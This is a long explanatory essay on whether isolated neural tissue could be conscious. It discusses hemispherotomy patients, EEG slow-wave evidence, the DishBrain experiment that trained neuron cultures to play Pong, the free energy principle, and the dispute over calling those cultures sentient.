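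People who have had one hemisphere removed still have experiences, which is the main reason to suspect that a disconnected hemisphere does too. A disconnected hemisphere also has the history in a body that Croxford and Bayne find missing in organoids, though that history is often abnormal because many patients' brains were damaged from birth. The main reason for doubt comes from animal experiments in which researchers undercut a piece of cortex but left it in place. A piece of 10 by 6 millimetres was mostly silent, with a burst every 10 to 30 seconds. A piece of 30 by 20 millimetres settled into a slow oscillation of about one cycle per second, like that of dreamless sleep.

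The remaining candidate is the organoid. Bayne and colleagues consider it a stronger candidate because it develops as an intact whole, without the injury suffered by a severed hemisphere or an extracted brain, but a weaker one because it has never interacted with a world. Kataoka, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Transplantation in Animals* that an organoid transplanted into an animal's brain might become an island before it connects to the host's neurons, because the host's blood vessels would help it mature. They think it unlikely that current organoids are conscious.

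If a patient had an island of awareness, it would be unclear whether its experiences belonged to the patient or to a second subject whose interests might conflict with the patient's. If those experiences felt bad, surgeons would have a reason to remove damaged hemispheres rather than disconnect them, but they would have to weigh that reason against the greater risks of removal.

### Brain networks that survive the operation

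The earliest evidence from hemispherotomy patients came from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to neural activity. Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned the two boys 39 and 31 months after surgery. As expected, activity in the two hemispheres was almost uncorrelated. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was low, but its activity was still organised into the usual networks, including those for vision, hearing and movement. Some of this could have come from the blood supply, which both hemispheres share. In one boy, the isolated cortex seemed linked to the cerebellum, but when the researchers removed the signal of a large vein, that link disappeared and the networks within the hemisphere remained.

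The team also tried to estimate how conscious each hemisphere was. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on scans of 45 adults with brain damage. Some were in a vegetative state, in which patients are awake at times but show only reflexes, and the others were minimally conscious, with some purposeful behaviour. The classifier gave the older boy's connected hemisphere a 96% probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group and his isolated hemisphere a 65% probability. These numbers mean little because the classifier had no category for a healthy brain. Minimally conscious was the highest rating it could give the boy's connected hemisphere, even though he spoke three languages.

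Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*. The default-mode network is a set of brain areas that become more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. The team scanned 26 patients and 24 healthy people, but only eight patients had an isolated hemisphere intact enough to analyse. In those eight, activity in the network's areas still rose and fell together about as strongly as in healthy people. Activity in some other areas usually tends to fall when the network's activity rises, but this pattern was weaker in the isolated hemispheres.

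Bauer and colleagues regard default-mode activity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. The finding may be even less informative than this implies, since Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in deep sleep, general anaesthesia and coma. The scans do show that isolated cortex neither falls silent nor fires at random.

### An awake child with half a brain in slow waves

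EEG measures electrical activity more directly. Colombo and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the islands paper, searched the records of a Milan epilepsy centre for children who had an EEG while awake both before and after surgery. Ten children met their criteria. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The children were 2 to 11 years old at the first recording, which was up to a year before the operation. The second was 7 to 35 months after the operation, with an average of 20 months. The children lay quietly, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons.

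A neurologist removed every stretch that contained epileptic discharges, which left an average of about seven minutes per recording. The team then calculated two quantities. Slow delta power is the strength of the signal between 0.5 and 2 cycles per second, the range of the large waves of deep sleep. The spectral exponent describes how quickly power declines as frequency rises. It is the slope b of the straight line that best fits

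log P(f) = a + b log f

where P(f) is the power at frequency f. If b is −2, doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter, and if b is −3, to an eighth. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity makes up more of the signal. The exponent is useful here because it depends on the balance between frequencies, whereas a damaged hemisphere might produce a weaker signal simply because it has less tissue. In earlier research, it also distinguished conscious from unconscious states fairly well, including in people who were dreaming under the anaesthetic ketamine and couldn't respond.

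Before surgery, the two sides had similar slow delta power and only slightly different exponents. After surgery, slow delta power rose and the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten children. On the connected side, neither measure changed significantly on average.

The team compared the new values with recordings of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime EEG. The connected hemispheres matched those of the healthy children when awake. The damaged hemispheres had been closest to light sleep even before surgery, which may reflect the disease. After surgery, their exponents lay between those of N2 and N3, the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. Earlier studies had found similar values in deep anaesthesia and in the vegetative state. So a child could be awake and watching a cartoon while half of the cortex produced an EEG like that of deep sleep,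 and this could still be the case nearly three years after the operation.

The isolated cortex's activity only partly resembled sleep. It produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster rhythm that the thalamus generates in a sleeping brain. Its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of sleeping children, probably because the thalamus was no longer synchronising them.

### Why slow waves are not proof of unconsciousness

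Slow waves could plausibly prevent experience because cortical neurons briefly fall silent together during each wave, which interrupts the long chains of back-and-forth signalling that many researchers consider necessary for consciousness. Sleep experiments support this. When researchers wake people and ask what was going through their minds, they are less likely to report a dream if their EEG just before waking showed strong slow activity and weak fast activity. The isolated hemispheres show the same pattern.

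But the correlation has exceptions. Colombo and colleagues cite a large survey in which people woken from N3 sleep reported no experience about 70% of the time, so even deep sleep often includes some experience. *High-voltage, diffuse delta rhythms coincide with wakeful consciousness and complexity* (Frohlich, Bird and colleagues, 2020) describes an even clearer exception. Children with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have large, widespread delta waves while they are fully awake and acting deliberately. Some drugs have a similar effect, according to the review *Paradoxical pharmacological dissociations result from drugs that enhance delta oscillations*. Marcello Massimini, the senior author of the EEG study, told Scientific American in *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that slow waves are a proxy for unconsciousness but "not watertight".

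With only nineteen electrodes on the scalp, the recordings could have missed a small region that behaves differently from its surroundings, and in a few minutes they could have missed a state that comes and goes. Recordings from inside the skull would help detect small regions. In one patient with an isolated piece of frontal lobe, they showed burst suppression, a pattern seen in very deep anaesthesia, which makes experience there even less likely.

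The perturbational complexity index is a more demanding test. Researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how varied and widespread the resulting EEG response is. The index can detect consciousness in people who are dreaming or cannot respond, and it remains sensitive when delta waves are strong. However, stimulating a hemisphere that surgeons disconnected because of its seizures could trigger more of them.

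Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. That seems right, and it is important that the conclusion does not rule out reduced awareness. The evidence is considerably better than the evidence for organoids, because the tissue is mature human cortex and the comparison states come from children who can say whether they are awake. But it still relies on a marker that researchers validated in brains with a thalamus and a brainstem.

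### Lost input, lost output and lost arousal

The surgery cuts the fibres that bring sensory signals to the hemisphere and those that carry its commands to the muscles. It also cuts fibres from the arousal systems of the brainstem and neighbouring areas, which keep cortical neurons excitable enough for wakefulness. Because the hemisphere loses all of these together, this result does not by itself show that cortex needs a sensorimotor loop to be conscious.

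If the disconnected cortex is unconscious, that can't settle whether experience requires a loop. People who think it does would have predicted this result, but so would people who think experience requires arousal and not a loop.

The limited evidence suggests that a loss of arousal signals causes the slow waves. Slow waves also appear in ordinary sleep, when the brainstem's activating signals weaken, and after brainstem injuries, though the sensory nerves have not been cut in either case. Colombo and colleagues note that the connected hemisphere lost all its links to the other side and yet stayed awake, so the loss of input from other cortex is probably not the main cause. Slow delta power did rise somewhat in nine of the ten connected hemispheres, which weakens this inference a little. But *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of adults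 whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut, also indicates that separating the hemispheres is not enough to make one of them sleep alone. That leaves input from below the cortex, which includes arousal signals and the sensory signals that the thalamus relays. Dreams and severe paralysis suggest that the sensory signals matter less, since the arousal systems still reach the cortex in both.

Bayne and colleagues distinguish two ways in which arousal might be necessary for consciousness. It might be a cause of consciousness, as lightning can be the cause of a forest fire. A cigarette could have started the same fire, and electrical or chemical stimulation could likewise replace the brainstem's signals and perhaps make an isolated hemisphere conscious. Alternatively, activity below the cortex might be part of consciousness itself. In that case an isolated hemisphere could never be conscious, even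 with stimulation, but an isolated whole brain could be. Structures may also differ in their roles, with the brainstem triggering consciousness and activity in some of the thalamus forming part of it.

Some experiments in living tissue could separate the loss of input from the loss of output. Where the smell tract survives, Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether the isolated cortex distinguishes familiar odours from unfamiliar ones. Bayne and colleagues raise the possibility of operating on animals with and without sparing the visual input. Either experiment would provide input without output, but neither would restore arousal. Waking an isolated hemisphere to study it could create the suffering that people are worried about.

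### Restoring one connection at a time

A simulation would allow cleaner comparisons. A modeller could start with a simulated hemisphere that has a virtual body and simulated arousal, check that its activity looks awake, and then disconnect it completely, as the surgeons do. If slow waves appeared, the modeller could return to the same disconnected state for each test and restore sensory input, motor output and arousal, first separately and then in combination. Arousal could be as simple as a setting that controls how quickly neurons tire after firing. The modeller could also deliver the test pulses that are risky in patients and measure how complex the responses are.

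The simulated patch of cortex in the introductory example already has one of these combinations before anyone connects it to a game, because its background stimulation substitutes for arousal. A hemisphere isolated by hemispherotomy has no such substitute, so in this respect the patch is more like an isolated hemisphere that someone has woken up.

These comparisons would show which loss produces the slow waves, provided the modeller had not built in the answer by assuming what arousal does. They would not show which loss ends experience, because neither a simulated hemisphere nor a real isolated one can report whether it is experiencing anything. If activity below the cortex is part of consciousness, a single setting for arousal would produce an awake-looking EEG without restoring what was missing, so the modeller would have to simulate the thalamus and brainstem as well.

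The possibility that arousal matters more than the loop of input and output also affects when to take precautions. Raising the excitability of a detailed simulated hemisphere that is connected to nothing might be a more serious step than connecting a sleeping one to a video game. Neurons in a dish also lack a brainstem, but researchers can give them input and output through electrodes, which restores the loop without the brain's normal arousal system.

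## DishBrain: how neurons in a dish were trained to play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected cultures of mouse and human neurons to a simplified game of Pong to give them an input and an output. Cortical Labs in Melbourne did most of the work. The team included Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose free energy principle the experiment was meant to test. The experiment is about learning, though the word "sentience" in the title started a separate dispute.

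### Earlier attempts to train cultures

Cultured neurons had learned from stimulation before DishBrain. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* (2017) describes how Shahaf and Marom trained rat cortical neurons in 2001. They stimulated one part of a culture and stopped when a chosen group of neurons elsewhere fired more within 50 milliseconds of a pulse. The response was rare at first, but after many repetitions the cultures produced it quickly and reliably. The network was randomly wired and the experimenters chose both groups of neurons, so the groups had no evolved pathway between them.

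Other laboratories had trouble repeating this. Le Feber, Stegenga and Rutten (2010) tried the same protocol in *The Effect of Slow Electrical Stimuli to Achieve Learning in Cultured Networks*. It failed in some cultures, although responses improved on average. The training always changed the network's connections more than random stimulation or no stimulation did.

Shahaf and Marom's cultures could only switch a stimulus off, but Steve Potter's group gave cultures a virtual body. In *Neurally Controlled Computer-simulated Animals* (2000), DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues connected rat neurons to a simulated animal, or "animat", through 60 electrodes. The culture's activity moved the animat, and the animat's sensory input returned to the culture as electrical pulses in less than a tenth of a second. In 2008 Bakkum, Chao and Potter trained living cultures on a goal-directed task, using a method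 first developed with simulated neurons in *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*. According to the review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, the group also found that random background stimulation helped both simulated and living networks keep what they had learned. This is awkward for DishBrain, which used random stimulation as the penalty for a miss.

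In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, Potter said that DishBrain's advances were its more sophisticated technology, its analysis and its use of human cells. He also called the choice of Pong a masterstroke, because people interested in AI like anything that can play it.

### The cells and the electrodes

The mouse neurons came from the cortex of roughly two-week-old embryos, and the team put about 800,000 cells on each multielectrode array. The human neurons were grown from induced pluripotent stem cells, with about a million on each array. Mouse cultures were ready after around ten days, and human cultures grown by the main method after about eighty. For a later test of different kinds of feedback, the team also used a faster method that turns stem cells directly into mostly excitatory neurons.

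Each array has about 26,000 electrodes in eight square millimetres. The software can record from 1,024 of them, 20,000 times a second, but the hardware allowed the team to control only eight stimulating electrodes independently in the arrangement it wanted. These eight sat in a sensory area and provided the culture's only sensory input. The team divided the other recording electrodes among four motor regions. Activity in two of them moved the paddle up, and activity in the other two moved it down. The team placed the up and down regions alternately so that a pulse spreading outwards from the sensory area would not automatically push the paddle towards the ball.

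A stimulation pulse can register as a spike on the recording electrodes, so the software has to ignore the recording during stimulation. In a pilot study, the team found that its filter for this was failing, which may have made dishes without any cells appear to play. The team replaced the filter before the main experiment.

The engineers also influenced how well the cultures could play. In the same pilot study, an algorithm tried several layouts of the motor regions and favoured those that led to more returned balls. The team then used one layout for every culture. The choice of layout may have raised the scores, but it can't explain why a culture's score rose during a session, because the layout stayed the same. The software also adjusted for differences in activity between the motor regions, since a culture with uneven activity would otherwise have driven the paddle to one side and left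 it there. This only partly worked, and cultures with very uneven activity never did better than the controls.

### One rally

Suppose a ball starts near the far wall, well above the paddle. The software sends pulses of 75 millivolts to one of the eight sensory electrodes. Which electrode receives them depends on how far the ball is above or below the paddle. This is place coding. The rate of the pulses shows how close the ball is:

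pulses per second = 4 + 36d

Here d is the fraction of the court that the ball has crossed, from 0 at the far wall to 1 at the paddle's wall. Under this scheme, called rate coding, the culture receives 4 pulses per second when the ball is at the far wall, 22 when it is halfway across and 40 when it reaches the paddle's wall.

Every ten milliseconds, the software counts the spikes in the motor regions. If the "up" regions are more active than the "down" regions, the paddle moves up. As the paddle approaches the ball's height, the pulses shift to electrodes that represent a smaller distance. The loop from a spike to the next stimulation takes about five milliseconds.

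If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together ten times at regular intervals over 100 milliseconds. The ball bounces away, and the rate of the sensory pulses falls. Suppose that when the ball returns, the "down" regions happen to fire more and the paddle misses. The software then delivers about twenty pulses over four seconds, at random moments, to randomly chosen electrodes and at twice the normal voltage. After four seconds without stimulation, a new ball starts in a random direction. This rally had a length of one, because the culture returned the ball once before missing.

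*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of about 69 rallies per twenty-minute session. A culture therefore received random pulses for roughly four and a half minutes of each session, which would matter a great deal if it could find them unpleasant.

### Did the cultures get better?

The main comparison covered 399 sessions. Besides the mouse and human cultures, the team used three kinds of control. Some arrays contained only the nutrient medium, so electrical noise moved the paddle. In rest sessions, living cultures moved the paddle but received no stimulation. In simulated sessions, a computer moved the paddle at random. These are the average rally lengths that Kagan and colleagues report in their supplement:

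| Group | Sessions | First 5 minutes | Last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 138 | 0.674 | 1.129 |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 0.780 | 1.020 |
| Medium only | 80 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| Simulated | 38 | 0.832 | 0.801 |
| Living cultures at rest | 42 | 0.765 | 0.815 |

Only the two groups of neurons that received stimulation improved significantly, and in the last fifteen minutes both did better than every control. Every rally ends with a miss, so an average of L hits per rally means the paddle returned about L/(1 + L) of the balls. Neither group played well. By this estimate, the human cultures went from returning about 40% of the balls to 53%, while a dish with no cells returned about 47%.

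The supplement also gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Researchers usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. In the last fifteen minutes, the human cultures' advantage was 0.83 over culture medium alone, 1.14 over rest and 1.68 over the simulation. For the mouse cultures, it was 0.55, 0.82 and 1.30. These are respectable effects. The comparison with medium alone is the most demanding because that group scored best of the controls.

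The human cultures started significantly worse than both the medium-only and the simulated controls. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cultures were controlling the paddle badly at first, or perhaps exploring. Either way, about half of their improvement only brought them up to the level of a dish without cells. The main text also states that they started significantly worse than the mouse cultures, but the p-value in the supplement is 0.08, above the team's threshold of 0.05. By the end, the human cultures were slightly ahead of the mouse cultures, with an effect size of 0.36. Kagan and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better than rodent neurons. It is very preliminary, because the two kinds of culture also differed in age and in how the team produced them.

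Two other measures gave less consistent results. Both the mouse and human cultures missed fewer serves and had more rallies of over three hits as the session went on. But in the last fifteen minutes, the mouse cultures did not miss significantly fewer serves than the medium-only dishes, and the human cultures did not have significantly more long rallies.

The team also checked whether the improvement had a trivial explanation. The simulated paddle moved more than any other but did no better for it, so extra movement didn't explain the improvement. Cultures that missed fewer serves also tended to have more long rallies, which would be unlikely if they were just leaving the paddle in a corner.

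The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence for improvement. The 138 sessions with human cells came from only 11 cultures, and the 101 with mouse cells from 9. The degrees of freedom show that the tests treated every session as independent, though sessions from the same culture are likely to resemble each other. The team also did not randomise the experiments, and the experimenters knew which condition they were running, although a computer kept the score. These problems do not show that the improvement was illusory.

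### Noise, silence and no feedback

In another 486 sessions, the team compared three conditions. In the stimulus condition, the feedback for hits and misses was the same as before. In the silent condition, all stimulation paused after a miss, with no noise, and a new ball then started in a random direction. A hit brought no special pulse. In the no-feedback condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss and play continued, so the culture received no signal of whether it had succeeded.

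The team compared each culture's rallies with those in its own rest sessions. In the last fifteen minutes, rallies were longer than at rest by 43% with the usual stimulation, 21% with silence and 8% with no feedback. All three differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but only the cultures that received the usual stimulation improved significantly during the session.

In a control experiment reported in the supplement, the team put human kidney cells, which don't fire, on the arrays. Their rallies were 19% longer than the rest baseline, and those of arrays with only medium were 14% longer. Something about the game or the equipment therefore seems to raise the score even without neurons. The 43% for the usual stimulation is well above this level, but the 21% for silence is barely distinguishable from the result for kidney cells. Kagan and colleagues emphasize that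 silence worked better than no feedback, but this finding is much less secure than the finding that the usual stimulation worked best.

The DishBrain paper also describes the no-feedback condition as an open loop. The paddle no longer affected the ball's path, but the cultures still received sensory input, which according to the paper's methods encoded the ball's position *relative to the paddle*. If so, moving the paddle still changed a culture's next input, and a limited sensorimotor loop remained without contingent feedback. On this reading, a loop alone was not enough for the cultures to improve at Pong, and they also needed hits and misses to have different consequences.

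Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro*, claim more broadly that learning in any system requires feedback about the outcome of its output. This seems too strong. *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns* describes slices of cortex that learned an interval without having to do anything. For 24 hours, the slices received pulses of red light, followed by blue light after either a short or a long delay. When the researchers then presented red light alone, activity in the slices tended to occur around the time the blue light would have come. The median time was 150 milliseconds in slices trained on the short delay and 479 milliseconds in those trained on the long delay. A network can evidently learn that one stimulus follows another without such feedback, though it needs feedback to learn which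 of its own responses works.

### The free energy principle

DishBrain's penalty for a miss comes from Friston's theory. The free energy principle holds that any system that keeps itself separate from its surroundings acts so as to reduce the surprise of its sensory input. Surprise is a technical term here and doesn't imply a feeling. It measures how improbable an input is according to the system's model of the world:

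surprise = −ln p(o)

Here o is the input and p(o) is the probability the model assigns to it. An input with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6.

It is usually too hard to calculate surprise directly, because the calculation has to include every hidden state of the world that could have produced the input. The theory therefore proposes that systems minimise a more manageable quantity, variational free energy:

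F = Σₛ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

The sum runs over the possible hidden states s, such as the positions of the ball. The system's current estimate gives each state a probability q(s), and p(o, s) is the probability that the model gives to the state and the input together. The same quantity can be written as

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o)

The term D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's estimate is from the best estimate it could make from this input. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise, and a system with low free energy must also have low surprise.

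A system can lower its free energy by revising its estimate, which reduces D. It can also act on the world so that it receives inputs that are probable under its model. Friston calls the combination active inference. Someone who expects to be dry but feels rain can either conclude that it is raining or go indoors. A neural culture doesn't have expectations in this everyday sense, but the theory requires only that its firing and connections change as if they encoded an estimate q.

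Kagan and colleagues predicted that if cultures act to reduce free energy, they should change their activity to avoid whatever brings unpredictable stimulation. An experimenter could then train them by following hits with predictable stimulation and misses with unpredictable stimulation, without the dopamine or food that usually serves as a reward. The cultures improved at the game, as predicted.

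The team also looked for signs of surprise in the recordings. It divided the electrodes into clusters and calculated the entropy of the spiking in each:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the probability of a spike in a short time window. Entropy is highest when a spike is as likely as not, and zero when a spike is certain to occur or certain not to. The team expected entropy to be lower during play than at rest and to rise after the noise that followed a miss, and both happened. But entropy rose even more after silence than after noise, although noise was supposed to be more surprising. Entropy is also a doubtful proxy for surprise, because it measures how variable the neurons' firing is rather than how improbable their input is. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that entropy and surprise need not match, and call the results supportive but "not conclusive".

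### Why the result does not single out that theory

The noise after a miss was less predictable than the pulses after a hit, but it also used twice the voltage, lasted forty times as long, came at a much lower rate, and arrived at scattered electrodes rather than at all eight together. Any of these differences could have affected how the neurons behaved. Takuya Isomura, who has worked with Friston on free energy in neural cultures, told Scientific American that it was not yet clear whether the neurons were seeking a predictable environment or responding to something else in the signals.

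None of the three feedback conditions separates predictability from the other differences between them. A better test would follow every miss with four seconds of stimulation at the same voltage and rate as the unpredictable feedback, but in the same pattern each time. If unpredictability drives the learning, cultures should learn much less from this.

The theory could explain opposite results in the silent condition. Silence is very predictable while it lasts, so one might expect a system that avoids unpredictable input to learn to miss the ball. Kagan and colleagues reply that silence ends with a ball in a random direction, which makes missing less predictable overall than playing well. That is a fair reply, but if the cultures had learned to miss, someone could have used the predictability of silence to explain that too. The theory makes a firm prediction only after someone specifies what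 model a culture has and how far ahead it reaches. Kagan and colleagues say that future work should include such a model. In their 2025 review, they also concede that they could have based the feedback on other principles, though probably with different results.

### A simpler explanation

The neurons may have learned through ordinary changes in their synapses, without any model of the world. Many synapses become stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker when it fires just after. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity.

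In Shahaf and Marom's experiment, a pulse makes an input neuron fire, and sometimes an output neuron fires shortly afterwards, which strengthens the synapse between them. If the pulses continue, the input neuron soon fires again, after the output neuron, and the synapse loses some of the strength it gained. But if the output neuron's firing has switched the stimulation off, no further pulse arrives to weaken the synapse. Over many repetitions, the network keeps the connections that end the stimulation. *Learning by stimulation avoidance* bases its account on this rule, and its simulations show that the rule can reproduce learning like Shahaf and Marom's.

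Marom's own explanation, the stimulus regulation principle, is slightly different. Stimulation keeps changing the network's connections until the desired response appears, and then the stimulation stops, which leaves the connections that produced the response in place. *Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* (2011) similarly divides learning in cultures into a search through possible responses and the consolidation of one that works. Neither version requires the network to predict anything or want the stimulation to stop.

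This applies to Pong with some adjustment. A hit spares the culture four seconds of strong noise but doesn't end the stimulation, though the sensory pulses become less frequent as the ball moves away. The hit also brings a rapid train of pulses, like those physiologists use to strengthen synapses. So the connections active before a hit may become stronger or at least survive, while noise disrupts those active before a miss. Kagan and colleagues suggest something similar, but as a possible mechanism for the free energy principle rather than a rival to it, and both accounts could be true. But if plasticity alone would have produced the same improvement, the improvement gives little extra reason to believe the principle.

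If the cultures were simply learning to avoid stimulation, they should have learned to miss in the silent condition, where a miss stopped the stimulation for several seconds. They showed no sign of doing so, but the kidney cells scored similarly, so it is hard to say what the cultures did learn.

The noise may also have improved play partly by changing the state of the whole network. When a culture fires in a burst, the "up" and "down" regions are active at once, and the paddle gets no clear command. In 2005, Wagenaar and others broke up such bursts by stimulating a culture at many electrodes, as Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in the preprint of the review on neuronal cultures. If DishBrain's noise did the same, the culture's existing connections might have begun to steer the paddle without the culture learning which movements succeed. The team's alternating motor regions should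 have limited any such advantage. The activity of the "up" and "down" regions did become less correlated in the first five minutes of play, but time explained only 1.3% of the variation.

Researchers could test this with a yoked control, in which one culture plays the game while another receives a recording of the first culture's stimulation, including the noise. This is like replaying a simulated patch's inputs to a copy, except that two living cultures are never identical. Kagan and colleagues recommend experiments with stimulation decoupled from the environment, and also with a delay between a culture's activity and its effect on the game.

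### What the cultures learned, and what they forgot

*Representation and Learning in Neuronal Networks* loosely defines learning as changing behaviour to become more successful at a given task in a fixed environment. By this standard, the cultures probably did learn within a session. The main doubt is whether they improved by learning from the consequences of their actions or because the stimulation put them in a better state to play. Cultures that received feedback outperformed those that didn't, which favours learning from consequences, but the cultures without feedback also received much less stimulation of other kinds.

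Later analyses have the same ambiguity. Khajehnejad and colleagues found that the connections between recording sites, measured by how closely the sites' activity rose and fell together, changed considerably from the start to the end of a game but not during rest. The resting cultures received no stimulation, so the changes could reflect either learning or twenty minutes of electrical pulses.

The same team compared the cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which are artificial neural networks that learn from rewards. Each algorithm had 70 rallies to learn, about as many as a culture played in one session. The cultures achieved longer rallies on average, but 70 rallies is very little training for such algorithms, and the algorithms' average rally length did not improve significantly in that time. The result is some evidence that neurons need few examples to learn, but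 it doesn't show that they would still do better if both had more time.

Whether the cultures' behaviour was goal-directed depends on the standard used for having a goal. Kagan and colleagues call the goal "externally defined", which is accurate because the programmers decided that hitting the ball counted as success. The experiment doesn't show that the cultures represented a ball or a paddle. Kagan and colleagues point out that in a video of one game, the paddle often moved to where the ball would return before the ball had reached the far wall. That would be interesting if it were systematic, but they give no figures for how often it happened or how often it would happen by chance.

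Psychologists apply a stricter standard to animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat then presses less, before the lever has delivered any more food, it was pressing to get the food, whereas a rat that keeps pressing was acting out of habit. To pass a comparable test, a culture would have to stop hitting the ball once the pulses that follow a hit had lost their value, before any hit had produced those devalued pulses. This test is hard even to design for DishBrain, because nobody knows what would change the value of a stimulus for a culture, or whether stimuli have any value for it.

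The cultures were also tested over several days, but they showed no reliable learning from one session to the next and seemed to relearn the game each time. Kagan and colleagues find this unsurprising, since they used cortical cells, which are not specialised for long-term memory. But the cortical slices that learned to time flashes of light retained the interval at least long enough to be tested after training. Perhaps the Pong sessions were too short. The slices were trained for 24 hours, whereas DishBrain's cells did not survive sessions longer than about an hour and a half, probably because the dishes warmed up and the medium evaporated.

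The improvement is also harder to interpret because the cultures started afresh each session. If a culture always plays badly when the stimulation begins and recovers over the next few minutes, its scores will rise in every session even if it learns nothing about Pong. The evidence of learning would have been much stronger if a culture had begun its second session playing about as well as it had at the end of the first.

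## The dispute over calling the Pong-playing cultures sentient

Critics of DishBrain objected more to the words the team used for the cultures than to the cultures' scores, and above all to "sentience" in the paper's title. Most readers would take the word to mean that the neurons could feel something, but the team meant something much weaker. The dispute is partly about whether the team should have used the word at all.

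### Where the definition came from

The team took its definition from *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020), which defines "sentience" as being "responsive to sensory impressions" and states that the word does not refer to the capacity for subjective experience. In this sense, a system is sentient if it has sensory states, through which the outside world affects it.

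Sensory states are part of what the free energy principle calls a Markov blanket, the boundary through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. In terms of probability, the boundary satisfies

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Someone who already knows the state of a system's Markov blanket can learn nothing more about the inside of the system from facts about the outside. An animal's blanket would include its sense organs and muscles. According to the review *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, anything with a Markov blanket is sentient in a weak sense.

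In the DishBrain paper, Kagan and colleagues add that the response must occur "through adaptive internal processes". For "sentient behavior", they also require an intelligent system to learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and to infer from its input when to act and what its actions will do. These requirements go far beyond having a boundary with sensory states, and it is unclear which of the three standards the paper's title refers to.

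### The letter and the reply

Kagan had distinguished sentience from consciousness before the paper appeared in *Neuron*. In a March 2022 commentary, *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World*, Kagan, Duc and colleagues gave the example of blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can respond to objects there. The commentary calls this visual sentience without consciousness.

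The paper came out in October 2022. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, praised the experiment in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022) but said the dishes showed simple circuit responses, not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish". A blog post, *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022), called the science interesting but rejected the word "sentience", arguing that the network was not thinking or feeling anything. According to an essay on Philosophy News, Kagan told The Scientist, "I must stress we do not mean consciousness".

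In March 2023 *Neuron* published a letter by Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023), *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it, and 28 others commented and signed. The group defended what they described as a widespread negative reaction among scientists, and challenged the Pong paper's main claim, that cultured neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". They also accused the team behind the paper of overselling its work and leaving out relevant earlier research.

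Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*. They said that their usage was meant to be "deflationary and principled". They had used "sentience" as a technical term, like "surprise" or "belief" in the free energy literature, where "belief" means a probability distribution. They conceded that their introduction had omitted some of the work the critics cited, which they attributed to lack of space, and agreed that misunderstandings should not drive ethical debates. They proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field eventually agree on standard definitions.

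Some of their other points are weaker. They note that researchers have counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that their own usage fits many of them, but with so many definitions, almost any adaptive system would fit some. They also report that less than 9% of the response to their work was negative. But some of the most enthusiastic people may have wrongly believed that the neurons could feel, so a favourable response does not show that the wording was clear.

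### What else would count as sentient

A thermostat, a car's rain-sensing wipers and the blood pressure monitor mentioned in the Philosophy News essay are all responsive to sensory impressions. The bacterium *E. coli* is too, because it swims towards some chemicals and away from others.

Requiring adaptive internal processes excludes an ordinary thermostat but not much else. Some noise-cancelling headphones keep adjusting their filters to the sounds around them, and a spam filter changes what it blocks as people correct it. *E. coli* also meets the requirement, since it adjusts its receptors to the background level of a chemical so it can keep detecting changes.

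The two requirements for sentient behaviour are harder to meet. A bacterium probably doesn't infer what its movements will do, but a program that learned a model of Pong and used it to plan its moves would qualify, and few people would worry about switching it off. The culture is a more doubtful case, because ordinary changes in its synapses could explain its improvement even if it doesn't predict what its actions will do. The culture therefore clearly meets only the definitions that also cover many simple devices, and it may not meet the one that excludes most of them.

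None of these standards requires a system to feel anything, so meeting one is not in itself a reason to protect the system for its own sake. A system that fails one may still need protection, since people having nightmares can suffer while barely responding to anything around them.

### What remains once the two senses are separated

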